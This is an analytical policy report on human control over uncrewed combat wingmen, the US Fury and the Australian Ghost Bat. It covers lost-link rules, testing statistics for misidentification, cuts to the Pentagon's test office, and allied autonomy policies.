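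Short messages are harder to jam than video. Sending a 40-byte order over one second takes 320 bits per second, while live video might take 3.2 million. The same transmitter can therefore put 10,000 times as much energy into each bit of the order, so the order may get through jamming that would block the video. Many of the small drones that jammers have defeated in Ukraine depended on a continuous video link to a pilot. Their losses are strong evidence against steering a CCA remotely, but weaker evidence against sending it a track number and permission to fire.

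The link could still fail. The enemy could bring a jammer closer or shoot down the F-22, and the F-22's pilot might stop transmitting to stay hidden. The Air Force should therefore plan for interruptions, some of them long, but a CCA that flies close to a crewed fighter is unlikely to lose contact completely and permanently.

### Evidence and guesses about China

According to the Air Force's account of the 2023 forum, Kendall said that China and other adversaries were using AI aggressively and that the American lead was shrinking. In his book, he writes that some states and groups "will not hesitate" to use lethal autonomy, whatever the ethical concerns. This may prove right, but it is a general prediction, and the published extract does not identify a Chinese aircraft that fires without human consent.

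China showed the GJ-11, an uncrewed stealth attack jet, at a parade in Beijing in 2019, and several other uncrewed combat jets there in September 2025. It has also built a two-seat version of its J-20 stealth fighter. Many Western analysts infer that the person in the back seat will direct drones. If they are right, China expects people to take part in the fight, though that person might only supervise.

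Observers can confirm from a parade that an airframe exists, but they can't learn anything about the software that selects its targets. Kendall explains that outsiders would struggle to find out because the difference between human control and full autonomy is a trigger, usually a digital switch, which a state could secretly let software close. He concludes that nobody could enforce a ban without extremely intrusive inspections.

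His point also implies that it is hard to prove an enemy has delegated the decision. China would have just as much trouble verifying the July promise that American CCAs will not fire autonomously. If each side assumes the other has delegated, both may do so out of fear. Kendall has heard representatives of several democracies say publicly that they will pursue the technology because less principled countries might.

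Even if Chinese aircraft do not wait for consent, they will not necessarily fire first, because an aircraft has to find its target before it can shoot. If the Furies detect the enemy at 80 kilometres and the enemy detects them at 60, the Americans have 33 seconds before they are detected, about four times the 8 seconds the pilot takes to judge. Stealth, sensors and missile range can each matter more than the delay for consent. Software that fires at the first doubtful contact would also waste missiles on decoys and sometimes hit its own side.

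### What a Fury could do alone

A CCA that loses its link can still be useful. According to *Navy successfully tests new autonomous aircraft feature aimed at simplifying mission planning* (Ceder, 2026), Shield AI's Hivemind software lets drones fly without GPS where jamming has compromised communications with the pilot. That capability concerns flying rather than firing, but a Fury that can fly by itself can still search for targets, distract the enemy or draw fire. Kendall himself argues that if uncrewed aircraft are cheap enough, commanders can sacrifice them for a tactical advantage. This weakens the argument from speed, because losing a few Furies while they wait for consent is easier to accept than losing pilots.

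If a link fails, the Air Force has at least four alternatives to full delegation. It could let the Fury attack only the targets a pilot has already chosen, send it home, restrict it to defense, or let it act within limits set before the flight.

Of the options that don't let the Fury select new targets, finishing the attacks already ordered keeps the most combat power. If the pilot has designated A, B and C, the Fury can continue against them until the order expires, so jamming would gain the enemy little in the first minute. But the situation can change while nobody can call the Fury back. If the pilot had also designated D, the Fury would have to detect by itself that D had turned for home. If it lost track of C, it would have to give up that attack instead of looking for a similar fighter.

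Sending the Fury home is the safest choice for the people it might otherwise hit, but it gives the enemy an easy defense, since jamming four Furies would remove eight missiles from the fight. It would be better for the Fury to fly towards its controller first. Halving the distance between them makes the signal four times as strong, so the link might return within a minute or two.

A Fury limited to defense would fire only at something that attacked it. The directive's exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles covers only weapons that an operator can stop, and a pilot cannot stop a Fury that is out of contact. A mode that lets it keep choosing targets after losing contact would therefore probably need the senior review, even if the same mode were exempt while the link worked.

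Acting within set limits means delegation bounded by area and time that begins, or continues, when the link fails. The Navy used similar orders in a December 2025 test in which drones defended patrol areas. A Navy official said in Southern Maryland News Net's *U.S. Navy Demonstrates AI-Enabled Autonomy for Future Collaborative Combat Aircraft* that it was the first time her team had flown a fully autonomous aircraft on a mission beyond its remote operator's sight. The article does not mention any loss of contact.

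Limits can make this kind of delegation much less dangerous. The Fury could, for example, be allowed to attack only inside airspace closed to civilians, only aircraft that emit an enemy fighter's radar signal, and only for three minutes after losing contact. Carrying only two missiles also limits the harm it can do, though it could still destroy two airliners.

Finishing the ordered attacks and then flying back towards the controller seems the best default. It gives up some targets, especially enemy reinforcements that arrive during the jamming, and in a large war that could be a serious loss. The case for letting software choose among those reinforcements is strongest over closed airspace, when the enemy can keep the links down for a long time and the Furies are defending something too important to lose.

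### The rule that disappeared in 2023

The directive once had a specific rule about lost links. Paragraph 4.c.(1) of the 2012 version required semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to be designed so that, "in the event of degraded or lost communications," they did not select and attack targets that an authorized human operator had not already selected. A Fury ordered to attack targets A, B and C could still have attacked those three after losing its link, but could not have added E.

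The sentence is missing from the 2023 text. The matching paragraph, 1.2.d.(1), exempts semi-autonomous weapons from the senior review if they have no modes "in which they are intended to function as an autonomous weapon system", and does not mention communications. Trouble with communications appears only in the glossary, among the possible causes of failure.

There seems to be no public explanation for the change. Scharre's paragraph-by-paragraph review of the new text does not mention the deletion, though he had said he would comment only on the most significant changes. An official told Human Rights Watch that the Pentagon had removed a different phrase, "loss of control of the system", "for technical accuracy" and because people kept asking what "control" meant.

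The drafters most likely thought the rule redundant, because the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon applies whether or not the weapon's link works. A Fury that the Air Force intended to start choosing targets when jammed would not meet that definition. Even the 2012 rule did not bar officials from approving an autonomous weapon that kept choosing targets without a link, because it applied only to semi-autonomous weapons.

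The deletion alone is poor evidence that the Pentagon wanted to ease autonomous weapons into its arsenal, because so much of the restriction on uncrewed aircraft survives in the definition. It would fit that aim, though, and Klare (2023), in *Pentagon Seeks to Facilitate Autonomous Weapons Deployment*, thought the new version of the directive seemed designed for it.

The 2023 directive dropped the explicit design requirement. The 2012 rule governed how the weapon behaved after losing its link, while the 2023 definition depends on what people intend. Suppose jamming exposed a software fault that made a Fury attack E, although the Air Force never intended it to choose targets. The design would have broken a specific rule in the 2012 text. Under the 2023 text, the attack would count as a failure, and the directive requires designers only to reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels".

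## How is the software tested, and how are pilots trained to supervise it?

Pilots can judge an attack only if they can predict how the aircraft will carry out an order. Suppose an F-22 pilot orders a Fury to attack fighter C, and the Fury takes a route the pilot did not expect and fires while the unidentified aircraft, E, is just behind C. The pilot chose the target but had no chance to decide whether to risk hitting E. The Air Force can test the software to learn how it behaves, and must then teach pilots what the tests showed.

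### A wrong turn

Major Greg Search, a test pilot, was the first in the Air Force to operate a CCA, the General Atomics jet. In *A Rulebook for Surprises* (2026), he describes the first live flight in which autonomy software controlled one of these aircraft. The software had to hold an altitude and a speed while staying inside an area on the map. When it had to determine which way to turn to stay inside, it unexpectedly turned the wrong way. Search took over and sent the aircraft to a heading the team had planned beforehand, which reduced the risk of another surprise turn and a collision.

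Search calls such software an agent because it finds its own way to carry out a task. He argues that an agent's surprising move may be a good solution nobody had foreseen, although aircrews normally treat surprising behavior as a malfunction. In his example, one corner of a patrol area closes. A human pilot barely notices the difference, but an agent that used to follow the boundary may start cutting across the area to cover more ground. Somebody then has to decide whether the new behavior is a good solution or a malfunction.

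According to Search, Air Combat Command has drafted three volumes of flying manuals for CCAs. He has reviewed them and says that no existing guidance teaches operators to make that decision. He wants a separate manual for supervising agents, covering every airframe that uses the software. If each aircraft had its own guidance, a lesson about the software would require a change to every aircraft's manual. The Air Force already has such manuals for flight testing and for evacuating patients by air. He also considered amending the directive, but thinks it is the wrong place for such detail.

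His manual would classify tasks by how hard they are for the agent, which may differ from how hard they are for a person. For example, software trained to support ground troops inside a rectangular area might adapt more easily to a strike mission than to the same support mission in a differently shaped area. The manual would express the risk of each task as a probability and rate a task as riskier when the operator has little attention to spare. A pilot chasing an enemy fighter at full speed may manage only one command every five minutes.

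This argument is good for flying but weaker for weapons, because a pilot who has eight seconds to judge a shot cannot also work out whether an unexpected move by the software is a good one. Search expects agents one day to handle everything from engine start to the flight home "except for target selection and weapon employment", but he also lists the timing of weapon release among the tasks the manual should classify. The two statements are consistent if a person selects the target and permits the shot, and the software picks the moment. It might be acceptable for the timing to surprise the pilot, but never for the target to.

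Search's article is one person's account of a simple flight without weapons. He does not explain what caused the wrong turn or how often the software made such mistakes, and the supplier may have fixed the fault since. He now works at the headquarters of Air Combat Command, though the views are his own, so he knows the draft manuals well but may have a stake in what replaces them. Still, he had to step in himself, and a test pilot has little reason to invent an embarrassing mistake by an aircraft he wants the service to adopt.

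### Operators instead of test pilots

The Experimental Operations Unit at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada works out how ordinary crews should use CCAs. It began as a detachment in 2023, and its wing raised it to squadron level in June 2025, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *‘Kill More, Die Less’*.

In April 2026, members of the Experimental Operations Unit ran an exercise with the Fury at Edwards Air Force Base. Operators, rather than engineers or test pilots, controlled every flight, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Experimental Operations Unit accelerates Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*. They mostly practised deploying the aircraft and keeping it running, and the announcement mentions no weapons. Colonel Helfrich said that "an 85% solution" in a warfighter's hands today is better than a perfect one that never arrives. He was talking about the aircraft as a whole, not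 about error rates. That standard is sensible for refuelling procedures or radio menus but would be terrible for identifying targets.

A multi-day exercise in July moved to Creech Air Force Base, also in Nevada. MeriTalk's *Air Force Tests Collaborative Combat Aircraft in Operational Exercise* reports that the unit flew CCAs alongside crewed aircraft and ran simulated scenarios. The Air Force's operational test center observed under a new, faster process. Its commander said that his teams could collect data for fielding decisions from exercises like this one "well ahead of the normal process". Testers benefit from seeing operators at work early, but an exercise that a unit designs to learn tactics may not include the awkward cases a tester would choose, such as an airliner straying into the fight.

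Two Vengeances and two Furies left Creech for Florida at the start of December to join Emerald Flag, their first large exercise. Trevithick and Altman (2026), in *USAF 'Fighter Drones' Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise*, quote the unit's director of operations, Lieutenant Colonel Lyndon Bartlett, who had said in September that the exercise would be the first live demonstration of a complete CCA "end-to-end chain". He hoped that crews would begin to trust the aircraft and learn whether "the button I push to say 'target'" works. The button appears to designate targets, but Bartlett did not say whether the aircraft would prompt for confirmation before firing.

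Jensen, who commands the unit, compares training the software to training a student pilot, who learns to hold position and avoid other traffic before learning tactics. Human pilots learn to work with the software through repetition, much of it in simulators. Cantwell reports that the pilots at first asked for as much information and detailed control as possible, then for less as they gained confidence.

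This change reduces a pilot's workload, but it could mean either that pilots have learned which information matters or that they have stopped checking. Early impressions shaped trust in Scielzo and Lin's simulator study, so a long run of easy successes could lead pilots to relax too much. Planting bad requests late in training would show whether pilots are still checking.

The unit also wants the software to explain after each flight what it did and why, in language that pilots use. This would help pilots predict what the software will do on the next flight, as long as the explanation gives the real cause of its behavior and not just a plausible one. The directive also requires periodic reviews of training, so that operators and commanders understand the limits of the autonomy, including what an enemy could do to it.

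### What the directive demands of a test

The testing requirements in Section 3 of the directive apply to both semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons, so the Air Force must meet them even if a person selects every target. They also apply however the Air Force buys the aircraft.

The tests must show that the weapon works as expected in realistic conditions "against adaptive adversaries", so the people playing the enemy should be able to learn from each fight and change their methods. For example, they might switch off their radars, release decoys or fly close to an airliner. Testers must also check that the software withstands repeated cyber attacks.

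Testers must also analyze "unanticipated emergent behavior," which comes from the way parts of a system interact and which nobody programmed directly. Suppose each Fury has a rule to leave a target alone when another Fury is better placed to attack it. If their shared data is slightly delayed, each might leave C to the other, or both might fire. Testing one Fury alone would never reveal this, which is a reason to test in the numbers that pilots will command.

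After a weapon passes its first operational test, any further change needs suitable testing to confirm that critical safety features still work. The directive describes changes in terms of "operating states", which for a Fury might include patrolling, attacking a designated target and flying without contact. A table called a state transition matrix shows which states can follow which. If an update let a Fury go straight from flying without contact to attacking a new target, that table would change, and the whole aircraft might have to repeat its operational test.

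The directive leaves that decision to the Pentagon's operational test office, which also directs what data the services collect from a weapon after its first operational test. If the Air Force updates CCA software overnight, as Jensen hopes, the office could have to make that decision very often.

### Three hundred clean trials

Misidentification is hard to measure because it should be rare. Suppose testers present the software with 300 aircraft that are not enemies, and it never labels one as a target. That sounds excellent. But if the software's true error rate were 1 in 100, the chance of getting through one trial without an error would be 0.99, and the chance of getting through 300 independent trials would be

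0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049

or about 5%. A clean run of 300 therefore lets testers claim, with 95% confidence, that the rate is no worse than about 1 in 100. They cannot claim anything much better. A handy rule is to divide three by the number of clean trials.

| Error rate to rule out, at 95% confidence | Trials needed without a single error |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | About 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 |
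| 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 |

If testers see a single error, they would need about 470 trials, instead of 300, to rule out an error rate of 1 in 100.

Whether 1 in 100 is good enough depends on how often CCAs meet aircraft that are not enemies. In a war with 1,000 such encounters, that rate would produce about ten false labels. If pilots caught nine of them, one wrong engagement would remain. But testers would have to measure how many false labels pilots catch. Pilots may do worst in the cases that fool the software, because they often see the same sensor data the software uses.

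The arithmetic also assumes independent trials. If the 300 trials consist of ten situations repeated thirty times, and the software always responds to a situation the same way, the testers have effectively run only ten trials, and the true error rate could be as high as 1 in 4. An enemy will also look for situations that fool the software and create them on purpose, so an error that occurs once in 100 random encounters could occur in most of the encounters he arranges.

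Search proposes using simulators to give operators a "heatmap" of how reliable an agent is at each task. A heatmap is more useful to a pilot than one overall figure, but it needs many more trials. If 300 trials without a failure are split evenly among ten conditions, each condition has only 30, which is enough to rule out only failure rates of about 1 in 10 or higher.

Nobody will fly 3,000 live sorties for each version of the software. A simulator can run that many trials overnight, so most of the evidence will have to come from simulation, with live flights to check the simulator's accuracy. The directive encourages this by calling for automated testing tools whenever feasible. But if airliners look clearer in the simulator than they would to real sensors, thousands of successful trials will be worthless as evidence, and Search warns that sensor data may be worse in combat than in training.

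The two live missile firings in 2026 add almost nothing to the count. According to the U.S. Air Force, General White said the July shot let the team check its digital models against "actual data". Those data, however, concerned the release of a weapon. The aircraft fired at simulated targets in secluded airspace, and the published accounts mention no bystander the software could have confused with an enemy.

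Because the directive sets no maximum error rate, even a perfect measurement would leave somebody to decide whether a CCA is ready.

### A smaller test office

Congress created the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) in 1983 to independently assess whether new weapons work. Under the directive, it evaluates whether the weapons it oversees have met the standards for realistic testing. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered deep cuts to the office. He said it had redundant functions that slowed the delivery of weapons, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025).

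The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, counted the office's authorized civilian positions. The table gives the totals from GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) and the number assigned to air warfare, the area most likely to cover CCAs.

| Date | All civilian positions | Air warfare |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 89 | 14 |
| June 2025 | 30 | 4 |
| January 2026 | 45 | 6 |

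Accounts differ on how large the test office was before its staffing fell. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), lawmakers cite another part of the GAO report to say that authorized positions fell from 126 to 30. By either figure, the test office has partly recovered but remains far smaller than it was.

The order also ended contractors' support, which cut staff off from a central store of test data for about two months. The number of programs the office oversaw fell from 265 to 173 in a year, partly because some had finished testing, merged or ended. But remaining staff told GAO that they had to cover more programs and areas they did not know well. According to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), their gaps in expertise included electronic warfare. Testers need that expertise to judge how a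 CCA copes with jamming. GAO concluded that the cuts raise the risk of weapons reaching the forces with undocumented faults, but it did not identify any that had.

In the defense act for fiscal 2026, Congress required the Secretary to request enough money for the office to do its work. In their letter of August 2026, the lawmakers argue that he has not done so.

It is unclear whether the office oversees the CCA. GAO's tables count programs without naming them, and announcements about CCA tests mention only the Air Force's own test organizations. The directive requires the office to approve operational test plans for the largest acquisition programs and for any others it chooses to oversee. The CCA's budget looks large enough for the first category, but that excludes programs on a faster route called the middle tier of acquisition. In February 2026 the office oversaw only 15 of about 110 middle-tier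 efforts, and its staff worried that the services could use this route to avoid some tests.

Outsiders can no longer easily check which programs DOT&E oversees. In late July 2026, the office's *Publications* page still linked to a public oversight list dated 14 May. By 9 August, its oversight page linked only to a list that requires a military access card. The watchdog group POGO has archived earlier lists, but these don't show which programs the office has added or dropped since.

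On 30 July the office's director, Amy Henninger, also removed 25 years of unclassified annual reports from public view. The Pentagon said adversaries could use AI to combine scattered facts into detailed profiles of American weaknesses, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026). The risk is real, particularly for a CCA, because an enemy who knew which aircraft confuse the CCA's software could exploit that weakness. But a summary could report how many trials the testers ran and how many errors they found without describing the cases that caused the errors.

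## What human control do allies require over their own uncrewed wingmen?

American CCAs have fired only at simulated targets, but an Australian one has shot down a real aircraft. A person on board another aircraft authorized that shot. Australia's published policy did not require this authorization, because it lets officials choose how much human control each system needs. The published positions of Britain, Germany and Japan on autonomous weapons also do not require a person to approve each attack. The differences between countries will matter most when an American pilot directs an ally's aircraft, or an allied operator directs a Fury.

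### The shot at Woomera

The MQ-28A Ghost Bat is a jet-powered CCA that Boeing's Australian subsidiary designed for the Royal Australian Air Force. On 8 December 2025, a Ghost Bat fired an AIM-120 over the Woomera range in South Australia and destroyed a Phoenix, an Australian-made target drone. Two crewed aircraft took part: a two-seat F/A-18F Super Hornet fighter and an E-7A Wedgetail, a converted airliner with a large radar and a cabin of operators who direct other aircraft.

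Air Marshal Stephen Chappell, the chief of the RAAF, described the chain of command the next day. The target was handed off to the Wedgetail, whose "custodian" then "provided the command authorities" for the Ghost Bat to deploy, engage and fire, according to the Australian Department of Defence's transcript, *Press Conference, Sydney* (2025). The custodian was apparently the operator in charge of the Ghost Bat at that moment.

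According to Boeing (2025), the three aircraft took off from different places, and an operator on the Wedgetail took custody of the Ghost Bat in the air. The Super Hornet flew beside the Ghost Bat and identified and tracked the target, and all three aircraft shared the data. The Ghost Bat then moved into position, received authorization from the Wedgetail and fired.

The Super Hornet identified the target, an operator on the Wedgetail consented to the shot, and a third aircraft fired. A Just Security article predicted that future weapons would work as parts of a network in this way. The operator relied at least partly on the Super Hornet's identification, although the Wedgetail's radar could have served as a check. The test did not show how well that check works, because everyone involved already knew what the target was.

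The Australian government's written announcements do not mention the authorization. The ministers' release, *Funding boost for Australian-made Ghost Bat* (Australian Department of Defence, 2025), covers the aircraft, the missile and the funding. A later Australian Department of Defence article (2025) quotes the commander of the test detachment on his team's progress from idea to missile shot in nine months, but it does not mention human control either.

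Boeing called the event an "autonomous weapon engagement", although it said a person authorized the shot. Under the Pentagon's definitions, the Ghost Bat was probably a semi-autonomous weapon in this test, because people appear to have selected the target. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Australian MQ-28 CCA Downs Drone in Milestone Air-to-Air Test* notes that neither Boeing nor the Australian military said whether the aircraft could have found and tracked the drone by itself.

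FlightGlobal's *MQ-28A nailed AMRAAM shot with minimal human input* reports that the MQ-28A's AMRAAM shot took just four human commands. As with the Fury's shot in July 2026, it is unclear whether the operator approved the shot itself or only designated the target. Chappell's list mentions engaging and firing separately, which slightly suggests that the operator approved the shot, but he may have been speaking loosely.

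### Consent from the back of an airliner

The person who consented at Woomera was not also flying a fighter. Earlier in 2025, one Wedgetail operator had controlled two Ghost Bats at once on a simulated combat mission. Giving the decision to a Wedgetail operator removes much of the workload problem that a lone F-22 pilot would have.

Controlling Ghost Bats from a Wedgetail solves less of the problem as their numbers grow. Pat Conroy, the minister for defence industry, wants at least three uncrewed aircraft for every crewed combat aircraft. At that ratio, four Super Hornets would fly with twelve Ghost Bats. If each one sends a permission request every 20 seconds and each judgment takes 8 seconds, as in the earlier example, twelve aircraft would require 96 seconds of human judgment every 20 seconds. Each operator could handle two Ghost Bats, so the twelve would need six operators. A Wedgetail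 has about ten consoles, and its crew already has an air battle to direct.

Distance is another drawback. A Wedgetail is large and valuable, so it stays well behind the fighters. It can compensate with more power and better antennas, but its link to the Ghost Bat will still be easier to jam than one between two jets flying close together.

### A bomb over California

The next weapon test, reported around the start of December 2026, took place at Point Mugu in California. A Ghost Bat flew itself to the target area, chose an approach that avoided simulated air defenses, and dropped a GBU-39/B, a small glide bomb. Its operator sat at a ground control station. New Atlas' *Boeing's Ghost Bat drone drops first precision bomb over California* reports that Boeing emphasized that the aircraft could not release the weapon until the operator authorized it. Boeing did not disclose the test date or whether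 the bomb hit, according to UA.News' *Boeing Ghost Bat drone drops bomb in US for first time*.

"Could not" implies a software lock on the release, which is a stronger claim than Boeing made about Woomera. Any such lock may also have applied only to the test. Portfolio's *Megtörtént a nagy áttörés az amerikai teszten* (2026) reports that the team left the final approval to the operator for safety reasons. That would be a normal precaution when testing almost any new weapon, so it is weak evidence of how Australia would use the aircraft in a war.

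Human judgment is also easier to exercise over the bomb than over the missile. The bomb is meant for fixed targets, so a person can study the target for hours beforehand and it will still be there when the bomb falls, though civilians may have come near it in the meantime. An enemy fighter keeps moving, so approval of an air-to-air shot goes out of date much sooner.

### Control in nine stages

Australia set out its general approach in a 2019 paper for the UN talks on autonomous weapons, "Australia's System of Control and Applications for Autonomous Weapon Systems" (listed in Digital Watch's *UN GGE on LAWS*). Under this approach, people exercise control at many points in a weapon's life, from the government's first decision to acquire it to the evaluation after each use.

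In *Symposium on Military AI and the Law of Armed Conflict*, Lauren Sanders (2024), a legal scholar who spent decades in the Australian Army, describes a nine-stage system of control. It begins with strategy and runs through testing and legal review to rules of engagement and targeting orders, and lessons from each operation feed back into all the other stages. Sanders gives the example of a rifle. Before a soldier fires one, the government has decided to buy that model, testers have confirmed that it works, lawyers have reviewed it, and somebody has taught the soldier to use it. Orders then limit when the soldier may shoot.

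Its most important consequence is that a human does not always have to control the weapon directly when it strikes. Sanders writes that a fully autonomous weapon with the right design and limits could lawfully make lethal strikes without human intervention after the decision to deploy it. In the running example, two Ghost Bats could search a box of airspace and attack A, B and C by themselves if the earlier stages had been thorough enough.

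People can also use the earlier stages to rule out attacks. Whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive depends on the time, the place and the state of the battle. If the software cannot assess this, they can program it in advance not to strike when that assessment matters. For example, they might program an air-to-air weapon never to fire within 50 kilometres of an air route.

Sanders likes the approach but finds it incomplete. It largely describes what a modern military already does when it buys and uses weapons, so it is easy to adopt, but a military could adopt it without changing anything. With responsibility spread over nine stages, everyone can end up assuming that someone else has checked whether the weapon is lawful. She also wants Australia to decide which rules of war depend so much on context that a person has to apply them at the time.

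The second weakness is serious for the unidentified aircraft, E. The testers may have assumed that the rules of engagement would keep the Ghost Bats away from airliners, while whoever wrote those rules may have assumed that the tests had shown the software could recognize one. Both would have done their jobs properly, yet E would have no protection. A person who looks at E before the shot may also make a mistake, but knows that nobody else will check.

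### Reviewing each new weapon

Legal review has the firmest basis of any stage. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires Australia to determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. The United States, which is not a party to the treaty, reviews its weapons under the Pentagon's own rules.

Reviewing a bullet is fairly simple because testers can measure how often it hits at a given distance, but an autonomous weapon raises more questions. Sanders asks whether the software correctly identifies objects from sensor data, and whether it can detect that something else has come within range of the explosion and abort. Someone also has to decide how well the weapon must perform, which she regards as a matter of policy as well as law.

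The answers may depend on which missile the aircraft carries. *Australia explores European weapons integration for Ghost Bat* (Kadidal) reports that Conroy said in February 2026 that the government was looking at British-made weapons for the aircraft. A British missile might search a wider area after launch than an AIM-120 does. The lawyers would then have to consider the aircraft and the new missile together, even if they had already approved the aircraft with the AIM-120.

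### The policy of March 2026

Australia's newest rules are in its Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026). They require lawful use, adherence to principles such as reliability and explainability, and controls in proportion to the risk. Personnel must seek legal advice at the earliest opportunity when they develop or buy AI for a weapon.

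The policy depends heavily on the "Accountable Officer", an identifiable official who answers for an AI system at the current stage of its life cycle. When the system moves from acquisition into service, for instance, a different officer takes over, and the department must document the transfer. Officers remain accountable when they delegate authority, and nobody can transfer accountability to a machine.

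The Accountable Officer must also make sure that each system has an appropriate "control model". The policy's examples include direct human oversight (in or on the loop), human-machine teaming and machine-machine teaming. It does not define or rank these terms, and it does not require a person to approve each attack. The 2026 policy also does not use the phrase "meaningful human control", although an older article in the Australian Army Journal, *Autonomous weapon systems, international law and meaningful human control*, considered whether a national policy should expressly require it.

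This table compares the policy with the Pentagon's directive.

| Point | Pentagon directive | Australian policy of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Autonomy in weapons, with or without AI | AI of all kinds, in weapons and in office work |
| Human role | Weapons must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" | Human judgement is "central", and an official ensures an appropriate control model |
| Categories | Depend on who selects the target | None |
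| Senior approval | Three top officials, twice, for certain autonomous weapons | No special approval for autonomous weapons |
| Legal review | Pentagon rules require it | A treaty requires it |
| Limits on time and area | The weapon must respect the limits its users intended | None, though rules of engagement can set them |
| Testing | Realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts | "Robust" testing, in proportion to the risk |
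| Approval of every shot | Not required | Not required |

The largest practical difference is in senior approval. Even if the RAAF wanted its Ghost Bats to choose targets within a defined area, the Australian policy would leave the choice of control model to the Accountable Officer. Ministers and service chiefs would probably want a say in such a controversial weapon, but the policy does not require anyone to consult them.

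On paper, Australia's policy is clearer than the directive about who answers for the result. Australian officials must always be able to identify the Accountable Officer, whereas the directive spreads duties over many offices. But the policy's examples of Accountable Officers are capability managers, capability sponsors and design authorities, who all look after equipment. Such an officer could fairly be held responsible for a Ghost Bat with poor identification software, but much less easily for a single shot that a Wedgetail operator approved in eight seconds. The policy also makes that operator accountable for his or her own contribution.

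The policy may not have reached the people who choose targets. An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's website for professional education, reports that the military is still reviewing how to incorporate the principles into its doctrine on targeting and the law of war. Until it finishes, commanders have no agreed procedure for applying them. The article describes a commander who had to improvise a process and got it right by luck.

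### What Australian leaders have promised

Australian leaders have promised less than American ones. The U.S. Air Force said in July 2026 that its CCAs will not autonomously employ weapons. Chappell and Boeing described who authorized particular shots, but neither promised that the RAAF will always follow the same practice.

In August 2026, a journalist asked Admiral Mark Hammond, the new chief of the Australian Defence Force, whether he would support an international ban on fully autonomous weapons. Hammond called it "a decision for government". The journalist then asked whether Australia would inevitably follow if its enemies took people out of the loop. Hammond answered that strategic thinkers usually win wars and that Australia does best with allies, but he did not say whether Australia would follow, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *Press conference, ADSTAR Summit*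 (2026).

The officer's first reply reveals little, because a serving officer has good reason to leave a treaty to ministers. His second reply is more informative, because he could easily have repeated an assurance that a person will always decide, if one existed. The Parliament of Australia's *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons related issues* records that the department has also told Parliament it wants to use AI and autonomous weapons for "targeting, tracking and strike applications". Australia seems to be deliberately keeping its options open, while using close human control in its tests.

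### Britain, Germany and Japan

*Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, a policy Britain's Ministry of Defence published in June 2022, requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. People can exercise control by supervising the weapon in real time or by setting its operating limits beforehand. An RAF pilot who used area-and-time delegation might therefore comply without seeing any of the targets. The British wording is close to General White's "pilot-defined parameters" and much looser than the US Air Force's promise about weapons release.

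Germany's position is mostly political. The 2021 coalition agreement rejected lethal autonomous weapons that are entirely outside human control and called for an international ban on them. This pledge would probably allow a pilot to delegate an attack within a set area and time, because a pilot who sets those limits and can cancel the attack still has some control. The coalition government left office in 2025, and the agreement gave pilots no procedure to follow.

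Japan told the UN in 2024 that it does not intend to develop fully autonomous lethal weapons that work without human involvement. In June 2025, its defense ministry issued guidelines for developing equipment that uses AI, which rule out such weapons and call for designs that keep people responsible. Human involvement is a weak requirement, since a person who switches a weapon on is involved. The guidelines cover research and development, so they apply more to how engineers build an aircraft than to what a pilot may order it to do.

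The three countries' statements rule out weapons under no human control, which no air force has publicly asked for. They give little guidance on the choices air forces face, such as whether a pilot may order an attack on a whole formation.

### An American pilot and an Australian aircraft

Allies intend to fly these aircraft together. At a press conference in September 2025, Conroy mentioned an agreement with the United States on a common CCA architecture. Chappell called the Ghost Bat "completely interchangeable" with close allies' aircraft and said that tactics and procedures would match (Australian Department of Defence, *Press Conference, Woomera*, 2025). Portfolio reports that the Ghost Bat joined allied air forces in the exercise Valiant Shield in 2026.

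Even if the allies match their tactics, their rules of engagement may differ, because each government issues its own, often for one particular operation. In a variation on the earlier example, an F-22 pilot leads one Fury and one Ghost Bat towards enemy fighters A, B, C and D, and D turns for home. American rules now allow the pilot to chase D, but Australian rules forbid it. The pilot may then send the Fury after D but not the Ghost Bat.

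A pilot who designates targets one at a time could probably remember that. It becomes harder if the pilot designates the whole formation and lets software allocate the missiles. The software might assign target D to the Fury, then reassign it to the Ghost Bat, which has a better shot. The pilot's order would be lawful under American rules, but the Australian aircraft's attack would break Australian rules. To prevent this, the software has to account for which country's rules apply to each missile.

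Coalitions already have ways to handle such differences when aircraft are crewed. A government can restrict its own forces, and it often posts an officer to the allied headquarters who can refuse a target on its behalf. The last safeguard is the crew, who can call off an attack. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Australian F/A-18 pilots under American command reportedly called off dozens of bombing runs because what they found at the target did not match their briefing. Australia's Ghost Bat is uncrewed, so it has no one on board who could do this.

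The procedure at Woomera suggests one solution. An F-22 pilot could identify and designate the target, and an Australian on a Wedgetail could then give the Ghost Bat permission to fire. Australia would keep its veto, and a second person would check the target. The extra seconds this takes would be acceptable at long range but not in a dogfight. The arrangement also fails if the link to the Wedgetail drops while the link to the F-22 still works.

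Australia could instead load its rules into the Ghost Bat before the flight. This works for rules a computer can check, such as a border the aircraft must not cross or a ban on firing at anything flying away, but it works badly for rules that depend on judging intentions, such as one that allows an attack only on aircraft preparing to attack. Sanders expects rules of engagement for AI to need much more detail than those for ordinary weapons, and a mixed formation would need that detail from two governments.

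The simplest remedy is for the whole formation to follow the stricter rule. The pilot then has one set of rules to remember, and the only drawback is that the formation occasionally gives up a shot that one country would have allowed. In this example, the Fury would not fire on D. Commanders will accept that more readily if D is a single fighter on its way home than if it is a bomber that may return the next day.

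### Two approvals for one weapon

The senior review covers weapons that the Pentagon develops or fields, so it would presumably not apply to an Australian-owned Ghost Bat, even if an American were directing it. The directive's duty of care should still apply, because it covers anyone who directs the use of such a weapon. An American pilot could therefore be personally required to use an aircraft with care when no Pentagon official had reviewed it, and might not know how often its software mistakes an airliner for a fighter.

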